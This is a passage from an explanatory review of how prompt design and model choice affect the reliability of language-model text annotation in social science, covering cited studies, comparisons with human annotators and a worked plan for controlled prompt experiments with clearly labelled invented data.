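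The chosen prompts scored lower on the test texts than on the development texts. F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.92 for gratitude, from 0.90 to 0.85 for meaning making and from 0.91 to 0.85 for negative core beliefs. Without the test texts, the researchers would have reported the higher scores. A drop is expected when prompts are chosen for having the highest of many scores, but the test set is small, and the 95% interval for the test score on negative core beliefs runs from 0.76 to 0.92.

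### Why the range doesn't isolate the definition

GPT 5.4's best and worst prompts for negative core beliefs differ in their definitions, contexts and task instructions, and five rules appear in only one of them. The 0.28 gap between the prompts therefore can't be attributed to the definitions alone. The sweep also can't show what happens without a definition, because every prompt had one. Testing that would require removing the definition while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

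Anglin and colleagues also compared average scores across the 50 prompts with and without each part, which comes closer to isolating the effect of a single part. For negative core beliefs, switching between the four definitions changed average F1 by only a few hundredths. Each definition appeared in only about 12 prompts, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that no single definition caused the gap.

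The averages for the rules are harder to interpret because of how the rules were drawn. If every number of rules from 0 to 15 was equally likely, a prompt with a particular rule would have about nine others on average, while a prompt without it would have fewer than five rules. Comparing the two kinds of prompt therefore measures the effect of a longer list as well as the effect of the rule.

Even so, on average, only three of the 71 parts tested across the three constructs raised both precision and recall, and those by just 0.01. Most of the others made the model stricter or more lenient. For example, one rule excluded negative statements about particular individuals or "some people" from core beliefs. Prompts with this rule had 0.11 higher precision and 0.13 lower recall. The worst prompt combined several such strict parts, so it probably missed many of the texts that human readers had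 labelled "yes".

Two prompts with the same F1 can give different estimates of how common a construct is if one is stricter than the other. Suppose 25 of 100 texts show the construct. A strict prompt labels 20 texts "yes" and gets 18 of them right, while a lenient one labels 30 "yes" and gets 22 right. Both have an F1 of 0.8, but the strict prompt puts the construct in 20% of texts and the lenient one in 30%.

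A researcher who chooses a prompt by its agreement with human labels also adopts the annotators' habits. One optional rule in the gratitude prompts stated that some cheerful texts are happy but not grateful. GPT 5.4's worst gratitude prompt included this rule and its best prompt did not, though the rule's average effect was tiny. Anglin and colleagues read a sample of disagreements and found that the annotators had often counted general good feeling as gratitude, including in two birthday greetings. A researcher who wants to exclude general good feeling should therefore not choose a prompt by its agreement with these labels.

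### The same addition with six models

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, made a more controlled comparison. They fixed the codebooks in advance and then changed one thing at a time, such as the model, the examples or the style of the prompt. Six open-weight models, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, did four tasks from political science:

- rating how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, from 1 to 5
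- judging whether sentences from the European Parliament present climate impacts as near or distant
- labelling economic news as positive or negative
- sorting New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight topics

A different model scored highest on each task. Adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68. Across all four tasks, however, it lowered the average scores of the two strongest models, GPT OSS by 0.04 and Qwen 3 by 0.03.

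The effects of the two prompt styles were just as unpredictable. On the climate task, asking Llama 3.1 to think step by step raised its F1 from 0.57 to 0.64, while telling the model it was an expert political scientist lowered the score to 0.23. On economic news, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47.

The fall to 0.23 is suspicious because a model that always gave the most common answer to each climate question would score about 0.4. The persona may have made the model give unreadable answers or strongly favour the rare labels. The later questions in that task also apply to only about 110 sentences. The models ran at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, so small differences between prompts may be noise. The large differences are still a good reason to test a persona or a reasoning instruction on the model and task at hand before using it.

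### A score for each label

F1 can stay the same while many labels change, so *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) counted the labels that changed. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 classified the main contribution of 816 biomedical papers as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li borrowed three checks from survey research: changing the options' letters, changing their order, and asking which options were *not* the main contribution.

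Depending on the check, 10.5% to 25.4% of the labels changed for the model with 8 billion parameters. An average of just over 5% changed for the model with 405 billion. Labels for "interesting hypothesis", the rarest category, generally changed most often. The negative question is arguably harder, so some of its changes may come from the difficulty of handling "not".

Li also proposed a reliability score that needs no reworded prompts. The model answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of the *k* categories. The probabilities of "yes" are rescaled to add up to 1, giving *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and the score is

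*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / (1/*k*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities are from an even split. With three categories, *R* is 0 for an even split and about 1.1 when all the probability is on one category. Li treats scores of 0.7 or more as high reliability. Probabilities of about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.7. Scores below 0.06 count as little better than guessing. A paper on predators and prey got probabilities of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50, which give a low score of 0.13.

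The score has two weaknesses. Rescaling hides the difference between low confidence in every category and high confidence in all of them. A paper can be both a technical advance and a new finding, so a low score may reflect overlapping categories. The score also measures confidence, so a wrong label given with high confidence gets a high score. It is more useful for finding texts that a person should check than for deciding which labels are right.

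### When the prompt changes the conclusion

Li then used the labels to test whether technical advances get fewer citations than new findings. With the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels, technical advances got about 36% fewer, a statistically significant difference. With its labels from the negative question, the difference was 7% and not significant. The smallest model's original labels showed no significant difference, but three of its five altered prompts produced one. Across the three models, 5 of the 15 altered prompts changed whether the result was significant at the usual 5% level, though none of the 5 were for the largest model.

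Prompts can also change an estimate of how common something is. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Mistral labelled 37.1% of texts as against abortion when the prompt emphasised safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Human annotators put the share at 67.5%. A researcher without human labels could defend either prompt and would not know that both estimates were far too low.

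Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task and 199 prompts in all, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels in about 1.4 million regressions to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels gave.

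| Model | Found a difference that the human labels didn't show | Missed a difference that they did show | Found the opposite difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |

The overall error weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, so it is half the sum of the other three columns. Larger models mostly missed fewer real differences, but they found nonexistent ones about as often as the smallest Llama did.

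These are the error rates for someone who picks a model's prompt at random. Someone who searches for a particular result can get a wrong one much more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of those with a real difference, at least one combination failed to detect it, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it.

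Baumann and colleagues overstate these figures when they conclude that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make virtually anything look significant. Each hypothesis had about 90 to 126 combinations to choose from, some of them using models with only 1 billion parameters, and most of the prompts weren't paraphrases made for the study. With only the seven best models, it was possible to invent a difference in 69.7% of cases and to hide one in 68.1%. That is still alarming, because a reader would see nothing wrong with the one combination reported. Trying so many combinations is also cheap, since all the work done by GPT-4o and its smaller version cost about $520.

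Some of the wrong conclusions come from very small differences between the human and model results. For example, if the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.049 and the model's give 0.051, the model's conclusion counts as wrong. When Baumann and colleagues compared the human and model estimates directly, the two differed significantly in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions.

High accuracy doesn't prevent the problem either. One task had an F1 of 0.96 and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Camuffo and colleagues explain that errors bias a comparison when they are related to the groups being compared. Suppose that in each of two groups of 2,000 letters, 20% express gratitude. A model labels the first group perfectly but mislabels 60 happy letters in the second as grateful. It is 98.5% accurate overall, yet the measured rates are 20% and 23%, a statistically significant difference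 even though the true rates are equal.

Baumann and colleagues also estimated which features predict a wrong conclusion. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation that their analysis explained. This does not necessarily contradict the sweeps, because the researchers recorded only whether a prompt was long or short and whether it had examples, and they counted the F1 of the labels as a separate feature. If a better prompt helped by raising F1, they would have attributed the benefit to F1 and not to prompt design. In the same study, the best and worst prompts for a task differed in F1 by more than 10 points on average.

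### Choosing by labels or by results

Suppose a researcher runs 50 gratitude prompts on last year's letters and this year's. If she chooses the prompt that agrees best with human labels on a sample before she looks at the difference between the years, she selects for accurate labels. She may still favour a prompt that happens to suit the sample. If she instead computes the difference under all 50 and reports the prompt with the largest rise, she favours prompts whose errors create a rise, even though the one she reports looks just as reasonable in print.

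The first procedure can select a prompt that scored well by luck. To guard against this, researchers can score the winning prompt once on labelled texts that were not used to choose it, as Anglin and colleagues did. McLaren and colleagues recommend the same check for anyone who revises a prompt repeatedly. As an alternative, they suggest giving the model the human annotators' codebook unchanged, which leaves nothing to tune.

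When Baumann and colleagues used a human-labelled sample to choose the best of 18 models for each hypothesis, the overall error was only about 4 percentage points lower than when they always used GPT-4o. One reason for the small gain is that GPT-4o was already the best choice about half the time. Another is that a sample chosen to measure accuracy may not show whether the errors fall more heavily on one group.

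### Remedies and their costs

Human labels can also go directly into the analysis. Baumann and colleagues compared several ways of using them:

| Use of human labels | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model's labels where human ones exist | Keeps the full set of texts | Invents differences 30% to 38% of the time |
| Statistically correct the model's labels | Can cut invented differences to about 5% | Misses real differences up to 60 percentage points more often |
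| Use 100 human labels alone | Invents differences about 10% of the time | Leaves a small sample, which can miss real differences |
| Use 1,000 human labels alone | Lowers overall error to about 20% | Requires people to label 1,000 texts |

The corrections use the human-labelled texts to estimate the model's errors and then adjust the result for them. That removes bias but adds uncertainty, so real differences more often fail to reach statistical significance.

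With 1,000 human labels, using them alone gave the lowest overall error of any method, but the test favoured this approach. Baumann and colleagues defined the right answer by the full set of human labels, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed, so a random sample of those labels could differ from the right answer only by chance. In a real project, annotators' mistakes would also add error. The models tested are now old, so current ones may have lower error rates.

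Camuffo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many prompts, models and repeat runs to use, then combining all the labels instead of choosing one prompt. This makes it harder to pick a favourable result, but it can't remove an error that the prompts share. In the abortion example, any average of the two prompts' results would fall between 37.1% and 53.9%, well below the human figure.

Researchers in other fields limit this kind of choice by preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. But with a language model, someone can secretly try many prompts and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompt and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tested prompts on it beforehand.

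They tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The second was how often people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, 73.9% of the false results on the first question and 72.7% on the second disappeared with the next model. In the preregistered test, 6 of 7 disappeared.

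The food result is less impressive than it looks. A result counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, across only 100 pairs of days. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so a result that arose by luck would disappear on the next try about 69% of the time. The method is still useful, because many of the results it is meant to stop are lucky ones. It protects less against a prompt that misleads successive models in the same way, and the researcher has to wait for a new model to get an answer.

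## Whether people change their ratings in the same way

Some texts support more than one label. A reader could take "the dog ran towards me" as expressing joy or fear, and slightly different instructions might affect which one they choose. If people's labels also shift when the instructions change, then part of a model's shift may reflect real ambiguity in the text or the construct, which a perfectly stable model's labels would not show. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether people's labels shift too by making the same changes to people's instructions and models' prompts.

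### Matched changes

Five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion. Each model answered every version of the prompt 100 times per text. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, on about a tenth of the texts. Each of these tasks had a basic prompt and nine altered versions, and ten people recruited online rated each text under each version. No one saw more than one version for the same task, so any comparison of human ratings between versions is between different groups of people.

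The table shows which changes made people's answers differ significantly from those under the basic prompt (*p* < 0.05).

| Change | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | Yes (both versions tested) | Yes |
| Different order of labels | Yes | No |
| Typing error in the labels | No | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | No | No |
| Different conjunction before the last label | No | No |
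| Added definitions | Yes | No |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No |
| Request to be careful | No | Yes |

Replacing the labels also had the largest effect on the models, though some of that effect is unavoidable, as with changes of scale. Definitions and confidence requests had moderate effects on the models. Capitalising the labels affected the models, mainly their ratings of offensiveness, but had no detectable effect on people. Asking for care affected people's ratings of emotion much more than the models'.

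Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models. That may be true, but reversing the labels did change people's offensiveness ratings, and one typing error changed their emotion labels. The significance tests are also too likely to find a significant difference, because they treat all the answers as independent. Each person rated 20 texts, so someone who finds everything offensive affects 20 answers.

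The size of the changes is harder to compare. The study measured how far the mix of answers under each altered prompt was from the mix under the basic one. The average distance was larger for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but chance may explain part of that gap, because small groups differ even when given the same instructions. If half of all readers would call a text offensive, two groups of ten given identical instructions would differ by about 18 percentage points on average, and two groups of 100 by about 6. The study did not give the basic prompt to a second group of people, so it could not measure this chance variation directly.

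The distances varied much more between prompts for models (a standard deviation of 0.14) than for people (0.03). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of the instructions matter less to people. But they chose six of the nine altered prompts for having the largest, medium or smallest effects on models, so this selection partly produced the wide spread for models.

Models' answers were generally closer to people's when both had the same version of the prompt. This is almost bound to happen when the change is a new set of labels, but it also happened when the offensiveness prompt included definitions, especially with both Llama models and Mistral 7B. This suggests that the definitions moved people's ratings and those models' ratings in a similar direction, as would happen if they understood the instructions in the same way.

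Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using only paraphrases. Ten freelance annotators rated 650 items under the same instructions as five model judges, with at least three people rating each item. On Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, agreement was 0.80 for people and averaged 0.40 for models. When the models were given an identical prompt repeatedly, their agreement was 0.89.

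The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. Subasic and colleagues describe the human figures as normalised to run from 0 to 1. If they rescaled kappa from its usual range of −1 to 1, then 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. That would fit the people's score of 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is usually close to Fleiss' kappa. People probably did change their ratings less than the models did, but it isn't clear by how much.

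### Splitting a task across screens

The layout of questions can also change people's labels, even when the wording stays the same. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets as hate speech or offensive language, and their labels differed significantly depending on whether both questions were on one screen or on two. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the figures from that experiment and from a larger one, which randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for the same 3,000 tweets.

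| Experiment | Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| First | Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| First | Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |
| Second | One screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Second | Two screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Second | Two screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
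| Second | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Second | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Splitting the questions lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by about 5 points in the first experiment and raised it by about 7 in the second. So even among people, the effect of a layout in one study doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

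Some of these effects have causes that apply only to people. Beck also found that annotators became slightly less likely to apply either label as they worked through a task. The last two rows fit this pattern, because people applied each label less often when they got to it in the second half. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as an explanation. Fatigue can't explain a change in a model that receives each tweet in a separate request, because nothing carries over from one tweet to the next.

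Reiter, Kern and colleagues (*Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, 2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed and varied whether the models gave the two labels together or separately, labelled tweets singly or in batches of six, and stated their confidence. Across the versions without confidence scores, the share of tweets the models labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 across the five layouts people used. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The models' shares varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as people's, although the two groups didn't get the same set of versions.

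By those ratios, the models' ratings changed somewhat more than people's, but they could also change in the opposite direction. Asking for both labels together lowered the share that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points and raised the models' share by up to 2.7. The models also differed from one another, as batching raised the share labelled as hate speech in three of them and lowered it in four. A pilot study with people can reveal an unclear definition, but it can't be used to predict how a particular model will respond to a new format.

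### Texts that divide people

If ambiguity causes prompt sensitivity, a model's labels should change mostly on texts that people also disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested this with 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Its three authors independently gave each text a yes-or-no label, and 13 models labeled the same texts using the same codebooks. All but the oldest model agreed with the three people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

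The researchers then divided the prompt into six components and included or omitted each one in every combination, which gave 2⁶ = 64 prompts. Seven open models labelled every text with each prompt. The gains below are the estimated increases in average agreement with the three human labels.

| Component | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | 3.1 |
| Label wording | 1.6 |
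| Role | 1.3 |
| Topic definition | 0.6 |
| Request to reason step by step | 0.6 |
| Description of the original paper and its data | 0.3 |

Definitions may matter more than the small gain from the topic definition suggests, because the classification rules also define much of the topic. For climate security, the topic definition was a single line about climate change framed as an international security threat. The rules described what counts, what doesn't and which cases are borderline, such as a text that says rising seas threaten a country's survival but doesn't mention security.

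The study measured disagreement between prompts as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the 64 prompts that led to a "yes" for a given text. This is the chance that two prompts picked at random give the text different labels. The next table combines the results for all 14 studies. Its last column shows the share of all disagreement between prompts that fell on texts where all three people agreed.

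| Model | People unanimous | People divided | Share on unanimous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.7% | 17.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8% | 11.9% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4% | 14.1% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 21.7% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.4% | 14.1% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.2% | 17.6% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 18.4% | 73% |

For every model except Mistral, two prompts were at least twice as likely to produce different ratings for a text that people disagreed on as for one they rated unanimously. But people were unanimous on 72% of the texts, so those texts still accounted for roughly half of the differences between prompts. Ambiguity that people notice can therefore explain why ratings change more often on some texts, but it may not explain about half of the changes.

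That half is probably an overestimate, since three people can agree on an ambiguous text by chance. If 80% of readers would answer "yes", three of them will be unanimous 52% of the time. But people can also disagree because one of them made a mistake. A small check with specialists suggests that mistakes don't explain all of the disagreement. On texts from two of the studies, specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time where the models agreed and 60% where the models were split. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

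Random variation doesn't explain the pattern for all the models either. The researchers ran one prompt ten times at temperature 1, which should expose any near-tie between "yes" and "no". GPT-OSS changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided people, but both Gemma models and Qwen2.5 7B did so on only 2% to 3%. Those three models' labels were almost always stable under a fixed prompt, but a different prompt could reverse them, so repeating one prompt would have hidden the ambiguity.

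Nobody gave the 64 prompts to people, so these results have no human comparison. The prompts also differed in content, so a changed label could be a sensible response to a missing rule. The study shows that models and people have trouble with many of the same texts, but not that people would change their labels as the models did. The same text can be hard for people because it is ambiguous and for a model because the codebook's category conflicts with what the model learned in training.

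*Observational Equivalence* offers more direct evidence that ambiguous rules were part of the problem, because a clearer codebook raised agreement both among people and among most of the recent models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that different judges make the same errors, but it lists several other possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and a reluctance to give top marks. Its data couldn't separate them.

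### Errors that don't average out

Even if people and models changed their ratings equally often, a majority vote could correct more of the people's mistakes. Suppose nine people each label a text correctly with probability 0.7 and make their mistakes independently. Their majority will be right about 90% of the time. If nine copies of one model have the same accuracy but all make the same mistakes, their majority will be right only 70% of the time.

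Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

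On the main dataset, the correlation *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Human annotators had 5.8 effective votes, so their errors also overlapped, but much less.

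Ambiguity could produce such an overlap if all the judges failed on texts that people disagree about. Kohli controlled for this by grouping the texts by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, but this accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. Most of the shared error on this dataset therefore seems to come from something the models have in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

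In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well a panel of models reproduces the whole spread of human labels, which matters when the disagreement between people is of interest. On three sets of texts, 32 models did about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels per text. They estimate that no number of similar models would do better than four human labels per text.

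People's errors average out only to the extent that they are independent, and errors caused by shared instructions are not independent. In the larger screen experiment, the 184 people who used the one-screen layout labelled 51.6% of tweets offensive, while people who used the other four layouts labelled 54% to 59% offensive. Recruiting another thousand people for the one-screen layout would have made the 51.6% more precise without bringing it closer to the other figures.

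## How to run a controlled comparison of prompts

Suppose a team wants a language model to rate gratitude in several thousand letters. The team has to decide whether to put the task instruction before or after each letter, and whether to include a definition of gratitude. It can test both choices in one experiment of 12,000 ratings. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* gives a price of one cent or less per rating, so the experiment would cost at most about $120.

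### One change at a time

Each question should be tested with a single edit to the prompt. To test placement, for example, a researcher can move the sentence "Rate how much gratitude the writer expresses" from before the letter to after it, leaving every other character unchanged. A short program can check this by splitting both prompts into sentences, sorting them and comparing the two lists. Karmakar and Chatterjee's placement templates would have failed this check, because they also differed in wording and examples. A test of wording can also accidentally change placement. In one pair of relevance templates in JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the query started 46% of the way through one template and 9% of the way through the other.

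The definition stays before the letter in both placements of the instruction. If the definition moved with the instruction, the edit would move three sentences in some prompts and one in others.

Deleting the definition also shortens the prompt. To keep the length the same, the team can put irrelevant text in its place:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | Gratitude means thankfulness to someone or something for a benefit. Pleasure at a good outcome does not count by itself. |
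| Filler | Assistants typed these letters from paper copies. They left out page numbers and the dates at the top of pages. |

Both texts have 20 words, though matching the number of tokens would be better. Filler affected the smaller models in Çelebi and Penczynski's study when the prompt had no examples. A third version with neither text would show whether length matters on its own. Testing this version in one placement would add 3,000 ratings.

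The gratitude prompt also had a worked example, the letter about the sister who drove all night. The team should leave it out of every version, because the example conveys part of what the definition says and would make the definition look less useful than it is. If the final prompt will include the example, every version should include it.

### Five wordings and two runs

With only one wording per condition, the team can't tell whether an effect would hold with a different wording. It should write five versions of the instruction and the definition, with a filler to match each definition, and use every version in all four conditions. Two placements, two definition conditions, five wordings, 300 letters and two runs make 2 × 2 × 5 × 300 × 2 = 12,000 ratings, or 40 per letter.

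The five versions have to ask for the same thing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, calls a paraphrase that changes the construct "a different instrument" and recommends that two experts check the wordings before data collection. Kishore also warns against near-identical wordings, which make the ratings look more stable than they are.

Researchers disagree about whether the answer format can vary between wordings. Kishore allows it, while Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, keeps it fixed. Messing's data show why fixing it is safer. In a test on multiple-choice questions, one of five prompts lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its answers were cut off. With that prompt excluded, differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score.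 Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised this to 70%.

A second run of the same prompt shows how much the ratings vary between runs. According to Çelebi and Penczynski, studies that ran one prompt 30 to 50 times found that 8% to 12% of labels changed. Similar totals can hide these changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one family in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

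Researchers should collect each rating in a separate request and send the requests for all conditions in random order. If they finished one condition before starting the next and the provider updated the model in between, any change the update caused in the ratings would look like an effect of the prompt.

Before running the full experiment, the team can check whether the model understands the definition. Mamaev and colleagues gave their models each definition without any text to label and asked questions about what the definition required. On protest and assassination, all three models answered at least 48 of 50 questions correctly. A model that fails this check probably can't apply the definition, though a model that passes may still not apply it when labeling.

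### Answers that aren't ratings

The team should record refusals and unreadable answers separately from ratings and from each other. Tian used seven categories: valid, out of range, refusal or hedge, cut off, several numbers, malformed and empty. In that study, 13.7% of all answers contained no usable rating, as did 48.8% of those from one model, Mixtral. The limit of 12 tokens per answer was especially unsuitable for models that reason first. All 1,024 answers from one of them were empty, so Tian had to exclude it. The output limit should be generous and the same in every condition.

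The program that extracts the ratings needs checking too. Tian's first program recorded some refusals as ratings of 1 because they contained a Chinese word for "a" that literally means "one unit". Tian later checked a stricter program against 226 hand-coded answers, chosen to include the difficult cases.

Missing ratings can bias a comparison if they are more common in one condition. On a scale from 1 to 5, if 3% of a condition's ratings are missing, its true average could lie anywhere in a range 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 points wide. This uncertainty could easily hide a small effect of placement or create the appearance of one.

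### Calculating the effects

The following averages are invented. Each one summarises 600 ratings (300 letters and two runs).

| Wording | Instruction first, filler (*A*) | Instruction first, definition (*B*) | Instruction last, filler (*C*) | Instruction last, definition (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.44 | 2.78 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.56 | 2.90 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 2.32 |
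| 4 | 2.86 | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.30 |
| Average | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.84 | 2.34 |

The definition effect is the average change from adding the definition:

½[(*B* − *A*) + (*D* − *C*)] = ½(−0.30 − 0.50) = −0.40

The placement effect is the average change from moving the instruction to the end:

½[(*C* − *A*) + (*D* − *B*)] = ½(0.04 − 0.16) = −0.06

The interaction is the difference between the definition's effect with the instruction last and its effect with the instruction first:

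(*D* − *C*) − (*B* − *A*) = −0.50 − (−0.30) = −0.20

The average placement effect of −0.06 is a poor summary here, because moving the instruction raised ratings by 0.04 without the definition and lowered them by 0.16 with it.

The same formulas work for each wording and each run separately:

| Effect (invented data) | Average | Range over five wordings | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
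| Definition | −0.40 | −0.43 to −0.37 | −0.41 | −0.39 |
| Placement | −0.06 | −0.10 to −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Interaction | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.08 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

The effect of the definition is far larger than the amount it varies across wordings or runs. The interaction has the same sign under every wording, but its size varies more than threefold.

The first table also shows why every wording has to appear in every condition. Without a definition, moving the instruction from first to last changes the average rating by 0.08 for wording 1 and −0.02 for wording 2. But if wording 1 were tested only with the instruction first and wording 2 only with it last, the averages would be 2.70 and 2.90, and the difference of 0.20 could be mistaken for the effect of moving the instruction.

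The team should also compare the ratings letter by letter:

| Comparison (invented data) | Identical ratings |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, run again | 92% |
| Different wording, same condition | 84% |
| Instruction moved, same wording | 80% |
| Definition swapped for filler, same wording | 66% |

Moving the instruction lowered agreement by 12 points compared with repeating the prompt, and rewording lowered it by 8. Placement therefore changes the ratings of individual letters, but many of the changes cancel out, so the overall average hardly moves.

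### How precise the estimates are

Each of the 300 letters was rated 40 times, so the 12,000 ratings are not independent. The simplest solution is to calculate each effect separately for every letter, which gives 300 numbers per effect. This is a paired comparison, so differences between letters that affect all conditions equally cancel out.

Suppose the definition effect has a standard deviation of 0.70 across the 300 letters. The standard error of the average effect, a measure of its likely error, is then 0.70/√300, or 0.040. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, treating them all as independent would give a standard error of about 0.022 and make the estimate look almost twice as precise as it is.

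Resampling by text gives a similar answer with fewer assumptions. A program draws 300 letters at random from the 300, allowing repeats, keeps all 40 ratings of each, and recalculates the effects. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. If some letters have the same author, the program should draw authors instead. The 250 coherence items in JudgeSense came from only 92 news documents, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated the analysis by document, which didn't change their conclusions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against this kind of interval when there are fewer than 100 texts.

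Resampling letters gives a standard error that applies only to the five wordings tested. To generalise to other wordings of the same request, the team has to add the uncertainty from having tried only five. The standard error for wordings is the standard deviation of the five effects divided by √5. The team can combine the two standard errors by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root, which slightly overestimates the total uncertainty.

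| Effect (invented data) | Standard error from letters | Standard error from wordings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0.040 | 0.011 | −0.48 to −0.32 |
| Placement | 0.017 | 0.014 | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| Interaction | 0.029 | 0.039 | −0.31 to −0.09 |

All three intervals exclude zero, but a nonzero effect can still be too small to matter. The team should decide on the smallest effect that matters before it sees any ratings. If it hopes to detect a change of 0.3 points in gratitude between two years, it might choose 0.15, because a prompt effect of that size could account for half of the change. By this standard, the effect of the definition matters and the average placement effect doesn't. The interaction could be on either side of 0.15, so that result is inconclusive.

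Fixing the threshold for a negligible effect in advance prevents the common mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof that a change is harmless. A small study can miss a large effect, so an effect can be called negligible only if its whole confidence interval lies between −0.15 and 0.15.

The threshold also determines how many letters the team needs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for paired comparisons. With one number per letter, it reduces to

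*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation across letters and *d* is the smallest effect that matters. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. For the definition effect, *n* = (2.8 × 0.70/0.15)², or about 171 letters. A small pilot can supply an estimate of *s*. The formula doesn't allow for differences between wordings, so it can't show that five are enough.

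The gratitude team could also use the two runs to check its analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and so should show no effect. The team could label the first run "condition 1" and the second "condition 2" and run the same analysis on them. If an effect appears, something is probably wrong with the analysis or the model changed between runs.

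### Right and wrong labels

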